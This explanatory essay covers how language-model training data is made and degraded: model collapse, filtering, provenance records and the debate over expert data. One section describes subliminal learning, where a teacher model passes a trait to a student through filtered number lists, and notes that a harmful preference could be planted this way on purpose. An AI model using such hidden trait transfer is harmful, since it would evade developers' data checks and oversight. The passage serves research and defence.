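Human labels are an imperfect record of what people want. Anthropic's crowd workers rewarded evasive answers because of how the company had worded its instructions. People in a hurry may also miss a false statement in a fluent answer. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details in its summaries, such as the writer's age, in cases where the model trained on AI labels did not. But when people ranked 70 examples without knowing which model wrote each summary, the difference wasn't significant.

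A disagreement between a judge and an annotator doesn't show which of them is wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues had one annotator label each pair and another person review the labels, so they can't say how often a second annotator would have chosen differently. Some of the judges' apparent errors must be errors by the annotators.

AI help could make human judgements better as well as cheaper. Bai and colleagues suggest that people and models might supervise AI better together than either could alone, though they didn't test this. *RLTHF* provides some support for the idea. It used a model to find the comparisons most worth a person's time, and the combined human and model labels beat labels from people alone.

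Checking a judge for bias also takes far fewer human labels than replacing it. A random sample of 1,000 human comparisons can show how often people prefer the longer reply, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a gap like the one between 64.9% and 60.2%. Mikhailov and colleagues paid their annotators an average of $25 an hour, and the annotators spent about 12 minutes on each pair, giving verdicts and written reasons on five criteria. At that rate, 1,000 pairs would cost $5,000, not counting review. A developer would have to repeat the check for each language, subject and new judge. For some combinations, such as medical advice in Yoruba, finding qualified people may be harder than paying them.

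## What is lost when models learn from model output

If each model in a series learns only from the previous one's output, the series gradually loses rare material and drifts from the original data. Researchers call this model collapse. Post-training seldom works that way, because each new model starts from human text and developers filter what they add. The losses in post-training are smaller and harder to notice. The new model's answers become less varied, it picks up the habits and mistakes of the model that produced its training data, and it sometimes acquires traits that nobody could find by reading that data.

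### Collapse in a small case

Suppose the lengths of office workers' requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 words and a standard deviation of 20. A developer measures the mean and variance of 100 request lengths, draws 100 new lengths from a normal distribution with those values, and repeatedly applies the same process to the newest lengths.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample points lie slightly closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate averages (1 − 1/*n*) times the true variance. With *n* = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, about 37% is left (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the standard deviation has fallen from 20 words to about 12. The mean also moves at random in every round, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 16 words from where it started.

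Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant from round to round. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because a few runs with enormous variance offset the many in which it shrinks. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), bias speeds up collapse, and the sample size then has to grow faster from round to round to prevent it.

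Rare material is lost first. If one request in 1,000 is about pivot tables, a sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will never write such a request, so later rounds of training on model output can't bring it back.

Total collapse, in which only one kind of item remains, takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the expected number of rounds before it happens is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. For a collection the size of the web, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. But the pivot tables may still disappear in the first round.

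### The experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for several generations and ran the experiment five times.

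Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced text about architecture. The ninth-generation model continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some strange text that it would never have produced. Discouraging repetition made the models worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

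The average results were less dramatic than the jackrabbit example. In an earlier version of the paper, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

Generating the text with beam search probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing each token at random, so it favours common text even before a model is trained on the output.

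A different software choice can cause a much faster loss. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studies vLLM, a popular program for running language models. When a user sets a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draws, vLLM gives every request in a batch the same draws. Training on the output makes the phrases those draws favoured more probable, and if the user keeps the seed for the next generation of the model, the same draws favour them again. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were distinct after three generations of a 1.6-billion-parameter model.

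| Random draws | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Shared by all requests, repeated every generation | 15.2% |
| Shared by all requests, new every generation | 95.5% |
| Separate for each request, repeated every generation | 99.8% |
| Separate for each request, new every generation | 99.9% |

So some reports of rapid collapse may be due to a setting that can be fixed with one line of code. Liu and Han found signs of this problem in the released data of a published experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model. The setting can't explain the OPT results, because beam search makes no random draws.

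With the seed fixed, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested still drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations, even though their wording remained varied. Counting distinct phrases can therefore miss a serious failure.

### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original articles after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when each round's output is added to the existing data instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The loss on unseen stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the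 stories accumulated.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic. The comparison still shows the effect of keeping those stories, but it provides little evidence about the range of human writing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from *d* features. Each round adds *T* examples, whose labels come from the previous model plus random noise with variance σ². After *n* rounds, the expected error is:

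- Replacing the data: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*
- Accumulating the data: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Noise from round *i* affects only a fraction 1/*i* of the accumulated data, and squaring that fraction gives the 1/*i*² terms.

Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers considered a fairer comparison in which each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

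| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Generating more text slows the damage, but only keeping the original data limits it. Even then, in this model, the error is 63% higher after 100 rounds of accumulation than at the start, while 100 times as much real data would have cut it by about 99%. Accumulation protects what a developer already has, but it does not ease a shortage of data.

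For pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### The dispute since then

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion by asking a different question. They wanted to know whether a larger training set keeps improving a model if a fixed share of it is synthetic. In linear regression with many more examples than features, they found that the error is approximately

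E ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the rule that produced the synthetic labels is from the true rule. More data reduces the first term but not the second, so progress eventually stops unless *p* shrinks towards zero or the synthetic labels are right.

They warn that even 1% of synthetic data can have this effect. That is true in the formula, but the effect is tiny because the share is squared. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, a 1% share puts a floor of 0.0001 under the error, and the ordinary error falls to that level only with 10,000 examples per feature. With a 30% share, the floor is 0.09, which the ordinary error reaches with about 11 examples per feature. The share and quality of synthetic data therefore matter much more than whether there is any.

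In experiments with small GPT-2 models, moderate amounts of good synthetic stories also slowed improvement. When trained only on synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones at first, but worse beyond about 30 billion tokens.

The two theorems are compatible because an error can stay bounded over endless rounds and still stop falling as the dataset grows. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows without limit. Schaeffer also helped write the accumulation paper and so isn't neutral, but the different definitions explain much of the disagreement. The group predicts that overall error won't rise catastrophically as long as the training data still includes real data, but that models will lose some rare material, though they don't know how much or how quickly.

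Newer work has mostly tried to find when collapse occurs. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) had already shown, in a simple statistical model of language, that training on synthetic data alone always causes collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from each other, a model trained entirely on another's output can remain stable if that other model has stable sources. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed proportions of real data don't seem to be enough, and treats the amount needed as an open question.

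### Which assumptions fit post-training

Experiments that replace all the data with model output are a poor match for post-training. Developers keep the web text, and a base model has learned from trillions of tokens of it before SFT begins. The model-written answers usually come from a different and often stronger model, so few models learn from a long chain of their own predecessors. Even in pretraining, Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration after one round of training on rephrased web pages, although textbook-style synthetic text did show some of the predicted pattern.

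The assumptions of *Strong Model Collapse* fit better in one respect. If one teacher writes every answer, or one AI judge labels every pair, its mistakes are systematic, much like those from the wrong labelling rule in the formula, so more examples from the same source won't average them out. There may also be little human writing at that stage to correct them.

Post-training also differs in its goal. Studies of collapse usually measure how well a model reproduces the original data, but in post-training some narrowing is intended, because developers don't want a chatbot to reproduce a spreadsheet forum's mixture of right answers, wrong answers and people reporting the same problem.

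But the biggest difference is filtering. Both theorems assume that nobody removes bad synthetic examples, while developers filter them out by running code, comparing answers with references and having judges reject poor replies. Whether this prevents collapse depends on what information the filter adds that the model lacks.

### Where new information can come from

A model can't learn new facts about the world from its own unfiltered output, because that output comes only from its earlier training, the prompt, or chance.

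Gan and Liu (2025), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, make this precise for the usual case, in which a developer builds prompts from a few real examples and has a model *M* write many more. They define the information gain as

Δ*I* = *H*(*M*(*p*)) − *I*(*h*(*e*ₚ), *M*(*p*))

*H*(*M*(*p*)) is the entropy of the model's output, or how much the output varies. The second term is the part of that variation explained by the prompt, and the rest comes from the generating model. If the prompt is the office worker's broken formula, a reply that only restates the complaint adds almost nothing, while one that explains a newer lookup function adds information from that model's training.

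Gan and Liu then derive an upper limit on the gap between a trained model's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic data:

gap ≤ *C* × (*D*₁ + *D*₂) + *K* × √((−Δ*I* + *B* + *H*(*e*ₘ) + δ)/*n*)

*D*₁ is the distance between the real task and the generator's usual output. *D*₂ is the distance between that usual output and the final dataset, after prompting and filtering. In the second part, *B* measures how much the trained model retains about the particular prompts and generator, and *H*(*e*ₘ) is the variation the generator contributes. δ covers losses from prompting and filtering, and *C* and *K* are constants.

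All else being equal, a larger information gain lowers the limit. Generating more examples (increasing *n*) shrinks only the second part. If the generator gets the task wrong, the first part remains no matter how many examples it generates. This resembles the floor in *Strong Model Collapse*.

This definition also counts random mistakes as information gain, because they vary in ways that the prompt doesn't explain. A high Δ*I* is therefore useful only if the output stays close to the real task. The formula gives a limit rather than a prediction, and Gan and Liu lacked the computing power to test it on language models, so they used simulated mixtures of normal distributions. In those simulations, synthetic data helped more when the generator covered parts of the target that the real examples had missed, and less when it added irrelevant parts.

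In practice, useful information or conclusions can come from a stronger teacher, an outside check, or more computation on each answer.

A stronger teacher model has learned from data that the student hasn't seen, or has learned more from the same data. This is the simplest explanation for why distillation works, but a company with the strongest model has no stronger teacher to use.

**An outside check** adds information even when it never supplies an answer. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of them. But the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%. The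 model often produced an accurate answer without being able to identify it, and an outside checker would have supplied the knowledge needed to do so.

The check can be imperfect. Suppose it keeps a fraction φ of correct examples and ψ of wrong ones. For a simple classifier with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds as long as the generator's error rate is below

*p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

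A check that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones gives a *p*\* of 75%. At that error rate, equal numbers of correct and wrong examples pass the check. Above it, more wrong examples pass than correct ones, and the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. A stronger model isn't always a better checker. In an experiment on news summaries written by Llama 2, the summaries Llama 3 selected made worse training data than those Llama 2 selected itself.

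A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 2%, a verdict carries 0.14 bits on average, because the model almost always fails. This also helps explain why RL needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

**More computation** can reveal consequences of information the model already has, though it adds no new facts. For example, the product of two large primes determines its factors, but finding them takes computation. A model can test a formula against unusual cases, compare several solutions, and then train on the best one so that it reaches the answer sooner next time. The eigenvalue experiment shows that extra attempts alone aren't enough, because the model must also choose well among them. In R-Zero, for example, the majority vote became less reliable as the problems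 got harder.

None of these would necessarily let the model identify which of the office worker's two price lists is current. The teacher model hasn't had access to the company's email, a script uses whichever list its author gave it, and reasoning can't recover a decision that nobody recorded.

### What a filter can't supply

A check also limits how far a model can improve. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a check, the digits deteriorated badly. When an outside verifier removed the poor ones, the digits became clearer, until they looked about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images.

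Yi and colleagues' analysis of linear regression predicts that such gains eventually stop. The model moves towards what the verifier scores as correct, including the verifier's errors, and may get worse again if it was closer to the truth earlier. A stricter filter changes how quickly the model gets there, but not where it ends up. The end result is excellent for mathematics with a proof checker, but selecting replies with an AI judge that favours long answers produces a model that writes long answers.

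### Losses in post-training

The best-documented loss is variety. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites work in which training on synthetic text reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings over several generations. Selection can have a similar effect in a single line of models. Yi and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical result in which repeatedly keeping the highest-rated outputs raises the average rating until almost all variety is gone. The loss had a practical effect in the RL experiments with many attempts per problem, where base models eventually solved more problems than their trained versions.

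How much this narrowing matters depends on the task. Someone fixing a VLOOKUP formula needs only one answer that works, but a thousand job applicants don't want the same cover letter. Narrowing can also hurt later training. If all of a model's attempts at a task are alike, they tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves RL without better and worse attempts to compare.

Students can also copy a teacher's style without its skill. Li and colleagues warn that a student may inherit a teacher's habits of reasoning, its preferences, and the effects of a sampling setting. A long explanation may imitate the teacher's manner without containing the reasoning that produced the answer. A model's style can be much better than its skill. In the Scale AI experiment, an AI judge preferred the model trained on LIMA's polished examples to one that was much better at mathematics. LIMA's examples came mostly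 from people, so copying style isn't limited to synthetic data. But a teacher model can supply a million examples in one style, which makes the problem easier to create and harder to notice.

Factual errors pass on in the same way, because training rewards the student for reproducing whatever the teacher wrote. The first model in the OPT experiment described an "18th-century" church and said in the same sentence that it dated from the late 19th century. The next model was trained on both claims. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), collapsing language models usually keep writing fluently after the content has become unreliable, so a quick reading is a poor test of synthetic data. Researchers have done less to measure directly how many false statements survive a modern pipeline with several filters. The number surely varies between a subject like arithmetic, where software catches most errors,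 and one like local history.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told the teacher that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained the student, another copy of the same base model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's much more often than it had before training. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

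One explanation is that a model's parameters link tokens that people see as unrelated. A teacher that likes wolves therefore picks slightly different numbers, and a student with the same parameters can imitate those numbers most easily by coming to like wolves too. A student with different parameters has different links.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is real but fragile. Their experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights *W*₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

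*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, α sets the strength of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complicated that change can be. The researchers trained Qwen students on 10,000 number lists, using Qwen's standard system prompt, a short instruction that introduces the model by name. They then asked each student 50 questions 100 times. The table shows how often the replies mentioned wolves; before training, the rate was 8.9%.

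| Rank | Same system prompt when tested | No system prompt when tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The trait passed on strongly only at certain ranks and when the training and test prompts matched, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. At rank 8, with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%.

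Large developers that train every parameter may therefore be at less risk from this effect than the original result suggested. The risk is less clear for customers who fine-tune models through a company's service. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned that way, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works. A model could pick up a harmful preference the same way it picked up a harmless one for wolves, and Nief and colleagues point out that someone could use this deliberately.

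### Filtering and records of origin

Subliminal learning is a problem for any filter that reads examples. The number lists never mentioned animals, so neither a person nor an AI judge could have told which ones to reject. A filter that compares models is more likely to work. According to Nief and colleagues, another team removed the effect by ignoring the tokens on which the teacher and student made different predictions. A developer can do that only with access to both models and a reason to suspect the teacher.

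Using a teacher from another model family is a simpler precaution against this particular effect. But the student may learn less, since the OpenThoughts results hint that students learn best from teachers in their own family.

*SynthSentry* notes that earlier studies describe how collapse proceeds but give no procedure for deciding whether a dataset of unknown origin contains model output. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers would need to share information about what their models had written, and that companies which collected web text before chatbots became common would have an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues are less worried about this advantage, since the leading developers already have the older text and can keep it.

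In post-training, developers can record the origin of an item when they make it. Li and colleagues argue that this history, or lineage, should accompany every sample rather than appear once in a paper about the dataset. They want releases to report the model that generated each item, the teacher, the filter and the verifier, and whether anyone checked for overlap with test questions. Liu and Han's results are a reason to add the sampling settings. For an invented spreadsheet item, the record might look like this:

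| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Forum post from 2024, rewritten by model A |
| Answer | Written by model B, which shares a base model with the student |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, separate seed for each request |
| Check | Script version 3, using the March price list |
| Attempts | 16 made, 5 passed |
| Overlap with tests | None found in May |

If the March price list turns out to be wrong, the developer can find every item that relied on it and remake only those. If model B turns out to have an unwanted trait, the developer can use the record to see which student models are most at risk. Without these entries, the developer would have to either discard the whole collection or trust all of it.

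Knowing which model generated a dataset isn't always enough. The work on networks of models implies that an unstable source can do damage through a chain of other models, even if the last teacher looks sound. The 175 Self-Instruct tasks, for instance, passed through several models before reaching later datasets. A developer can trace such a chain only as far as its suppliers allow, and for most open SFT data, the record ends with the name of a Qwen or DeepSeek model.

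## Whether human-made data limits progress

Better data explains a large share of recent progress in language models, possibly most of it. But the measured gains came mainly from filtering existing human-written text, which machine-learning researchers do without experts such as lawyers or accountants. There is much less evidence that spending on hired experts determines how fast models improve. Experts probably matter most for work that no program can check and nobody has written down.

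In 2026 the main dispute on this question was between Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Patel argued in June that data, including vast amounts of expert work, drives most progress. Greenblatt disagreed in August, and Patel published an experiment in September. By November Patel had changed his forecast for AI much more than his view of data.

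### Patel's argument

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel starts from sample efficiency, which is how much data a learner needs to become competent in a subject. He doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks developers mostly gave them better and broader data, and used computing power to produce more of it.

On this view, RL is a way of generating data in which a verifier selects the good attempts. But the verifier has nothing to select unless the model occasionally succeeds. Patel concludes that developers need demonstrations from at least hundreds of experts for every skill they want a model to have. One of his examples is a job listing for people who turn old documents into polished Word files.

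People learn from far less data than models do. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest published pretraining set, at 33 trillion tokens, is 165,000 times as big. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo's and Tesla's cars have used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of moving around in the world.

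One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for humans. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, too little to store the equivalent of a trained model's parameters. He also points out that evolution can't explain why models need so much teaching for each additional skill. A pretrained model seems to need something like a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person does not.

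Patel also cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data by distilling a model's public output but can't copy its hidden training tricks, so data must be what matters. This is weaker evidence, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their methods in detail, which also helps others catch up. And a company that distils gets model-written data, so its success is little guide to how many experts it would need.

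Rogers (2026) makes a similar argument in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The "bitter lesson" is the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Rogers suggests that language models may be a counterexample, because their success depends on the scale of human data as well as computation.

### How much data a bigger model would save

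Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps developers could close the gap with people by building much larger ones. Patel answers this with the formula that relates loss to parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

For a fixed computing budget, the loss is lowest when the parameter term, A/N^α, is β/α times the data term, B/D^β. Together the two terms then equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so its data term can grow to that whole amount without making the loss any worse. The data it needs therefore falls by a factor of

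(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28 in its 2022 Chinchilla experiments. These values give a factor of about 8.5, which is close enough to Patel's "~10". He is also right that the exact constants matter little, since setting both exponents to 0.35 gives about 7.

The calculation assumes that the developer starts from the best balance of size and data, but most developers overtrain their models, which leaves more to gain from extra parameters. If the starting model has *k* times the ideal number of tokens per parameter for its budget, the ratio of the two terms rises by a factor of *k*^((α + β)/2). The table shows the resulting savings. Its middle column covers growth from about 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion, roughly the number of connections in a human brain, as in an objection that Patel discusses.

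| Starting model | Data saved with 20 times the parameters | Data saved with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best balance | 4.5-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 10 times the ideal tokens per parameter | 14-fold | 34-fold |
| 100 times the ideal tokens per parameter | 63-fold | 200-fold |

So for a heavily overtrained model, Patel's limit is too low by a factor of more than 20. His conclusion still mostly holds, because 33 trillion tokens divided by 200 is 165 billion, which is over 800 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

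However, it holds only if we leave out the other senses. Patel estimates that sight, sound and touch would raise a person's total to between tens and hundreds of billions of tokens, a range that includes 165 billion. He excludes them because blind people and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else. That is a reasonable argument that no single sense is essential, but nobody grows up lacking all three.

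The formula also describes only pretraining with one kind of method. It implies that larger models alone cannot close the gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap a better learning method could close. It also doesn't measure how many expert examples a pretrained model needs to learn a new office task, which is the question that matters for post-training.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt accepts that human-made data matters, but doubts that buying more of it has made much difference. He estimates that if each company had kept its spending on experts to make or label individual items at about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25% slower, so a gain that would have taken three years would take less than four.

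Cutting spending to $100 million would be a large reduction for the biggest buyers. OpenAI reportedly forecast $500 million for acquiring training data in a single year, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments. Those sums cover more than expert labour, but reducing them to $100 million would reverse about 2.3 to 3.3 doublings in spending. Ryan Greenblatt says in the August episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that losing roughly the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't make a huge difference.

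Greenblatt's first argument is that companies spend relatively little on data. He guesses that leading companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing power, and he thinks they also spend much more on researchers. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it, which is a good reason not to assume that a cheap input is unimportant. But Greenblatt's estimate still includes some expert data. Both could be right if the first $100 million of it is indispensable and the next $900 million adds little.

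The spending ratio also leaves out data that companies make themselves. Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that generating data takes about 20% of AI companies' computing power. If that is roughly right, developers spend far more on data than they pay vendors, and most of the extra money goes to computing rather than experts.

Greenblatt also thinks RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build, and because AI does much of the building. DeepSeek's account of how agents built its environments fits this. Patel pointed to a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for the environment vendor Mechanize. The price suggests that Google values what the company makes, but Google could be paying as much for the engineers and their methods as for expert knowledge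 in the tasks.

Not everyone who builds environments agrees with Greenblatt. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a supplier to several leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe constraint. His company makes tasks that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and few people are good enough at such attacks to design them. He warned that trying to go too fast will "just produce slop". McIntyre sells this work, so he benefits if it is hard to replace. But money can't quickly fix a shortage of specialists, so Greenblatt's comparison of budgets would miss this constraint.

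The remaining argument is that skills transfer, so training a model in one subject improves it in others. Greenblatt sees no sign that Anthropic has hired large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models are good at both subjects and getting better. Those are easy cases for the argument, because software can check much of the work. He adds that even among skills without good checks, it's hard to find one that didn't improve a great deal between GPT-4 and Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model. But developers paid for plenty of expert work in law, medicine and writing over the same period, so improvement in those fields doesn't show whether the experts were necessary.

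His better example is how models learn on the job. He estimates that a current model can understand a large codebase within an hour about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, while models from a couple of years ago could only match a person who had spent a day. The model's understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. No expert wrote training examples about that codebase. These are one researcher's impressions, but they suggest that Patel's comparison of lifetime totals overstates how much data a trained model needs for each new job.

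*On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a blog commentary, interprets Patel as believing that AI learns to do a thing only from examples of that thing, which raises the question of how broadly to define the "thing". Repairing a lookup formula could be a single skill that needs its own experts, or a combination of reading a table, following cell references and testing a guess, all of which a model can practise elsewhere.

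Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment that would get much closer to an answer. One team would build a post-training process with the best current methods, public web data and very few experts. Another would use the methods of 2024 and a huge number of experts. He expects the first to do quite well. He acknowledges that the comparison is complicated if Mythos builds the process, because it might not be able to produce a model better than itself.

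### Testing old and new data

In September the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment by Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on a narrower question. For each year between 2019 and 2025, they took a published recipe for training a language model (its design and training settings) and a public text collection. They then trained small models using combinations of the two.

They used five computing budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and looked for the best model size at each. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They compared two collections by finding the least computing power the newer one needed to match the older one's score.

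| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Old version | New version | Computing power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo 2 | 3.7-fold |
| Text collection | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0-fold |
| Both together | | | about 15-fold |

The last row follows from Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year over six years. If the two savings were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44. Patel and Han call the effects mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in computing power, though, the savings seem to overlap a lot. Data still accounts for the larger saving, but the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 don't fully separate the two effects.

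The result may not hold for large models. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations (by the usual formula of 6 × *N* × *D*, counting only active parameters), a million times the largest compute budget here. Patel and Han themselves suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can absorb mediocre text, and if its developer filters too strictly, the model will have to train on the remaining text dozens of times.

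Quantity hardly mattered in the experiment either. At 20 tokens per parameter, training with 10¹⁹ operations takes about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection has 9 billion. A frontier developer would run out of that collection almost at once, so the size of newer collections matters much more at the frontier than it did in the experiment.

The experiment probably undercounts model improvements as well. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes account for most of the efficiency language models have gained from better algorithms. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which alone made up 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The other was the discovery of how to balance model size against data. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and Patel and Han chose the best size for every combination, so their 2019 recipe had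 both improvements from the start.

Those gains also grow with scale. Epoch AI reports from the same research that the Transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The estimates for frontier models extrapolate about five orders of magnitude further, so their exact values are not very reliable. Patel and Han add that many model improvements were meant to stop large runs from failing or running out of memory rather than to save computing power, a benefit that can't be measured in a small run.

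The choice of benchmarks affects the answer too. A 2020 collection called the Pile, which includes patents, medical papers and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their tests consist mostly of questions in ordinary English. The Pile could have done better than OpenWebText on a test of programming.

Most importantly, the experiment has no post-training, so it includes no expert demonstrations, preference data, rubrics or RL tasks. Patel and Han say that a great many of the gains of the past two years came from RL. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that better text made small models much more efficient, but it provides almost no evidence about the value of hiring experts.

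### Whether curation counts as data or research

OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb selects pages from scrapes of the whole web, using a filter trained to predict which ones improve a model. Researchers found the better pages by training models on different selections and comparing the results, rather than by paying experts to write them.

Greenblatt therefore counts this kind of improvement as research. Patel and Han count it as data, because the text changed and the model recipe didn't. Either label is defensible, but they lead to different forecasts. If progress depends on experts, it is limited by how fast developers can recruit them and check their work. If it depends on researchers who test filters, AI could speed it up by running many more tests. Patel and Han agree that their results are compatible with this second possibility.

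The same ambiguity affects broader claims about data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks better data could explain most of the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. But the evidence he finds most convincing comes from synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the computing power. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks data explains this better than algorithms do. Neither observation shows how much of the data was human-made.

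The supply of text is limited even when curation is treated as research. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, and Patel and Han point out that filtering a fixed stock has limits. They say they have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fall short, but they didn't test it. If it did fall short, automated researchers would only be improving how they select from the same pages.

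### Going beyond the best human work

So far, developers have improved data mostly by bringing it closer to the best that people can do. They filter out bad pages, pay specialists instead of crowd workers, and have models rebuild complicated software that people wrote. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the highest quality that developers can easily get from experts and their work. Above that ceiling, a model has no human work to copy, so it has to use computing power to construct examples better than any it has seen.

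Forethought expects the shortage of human-made data to slow progress but not stop it. It's often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, so RL can already produce better data than people do in some subjects. A model can also think for a long time about a problem, then train on the result so that it reaches the same quality faster next time.

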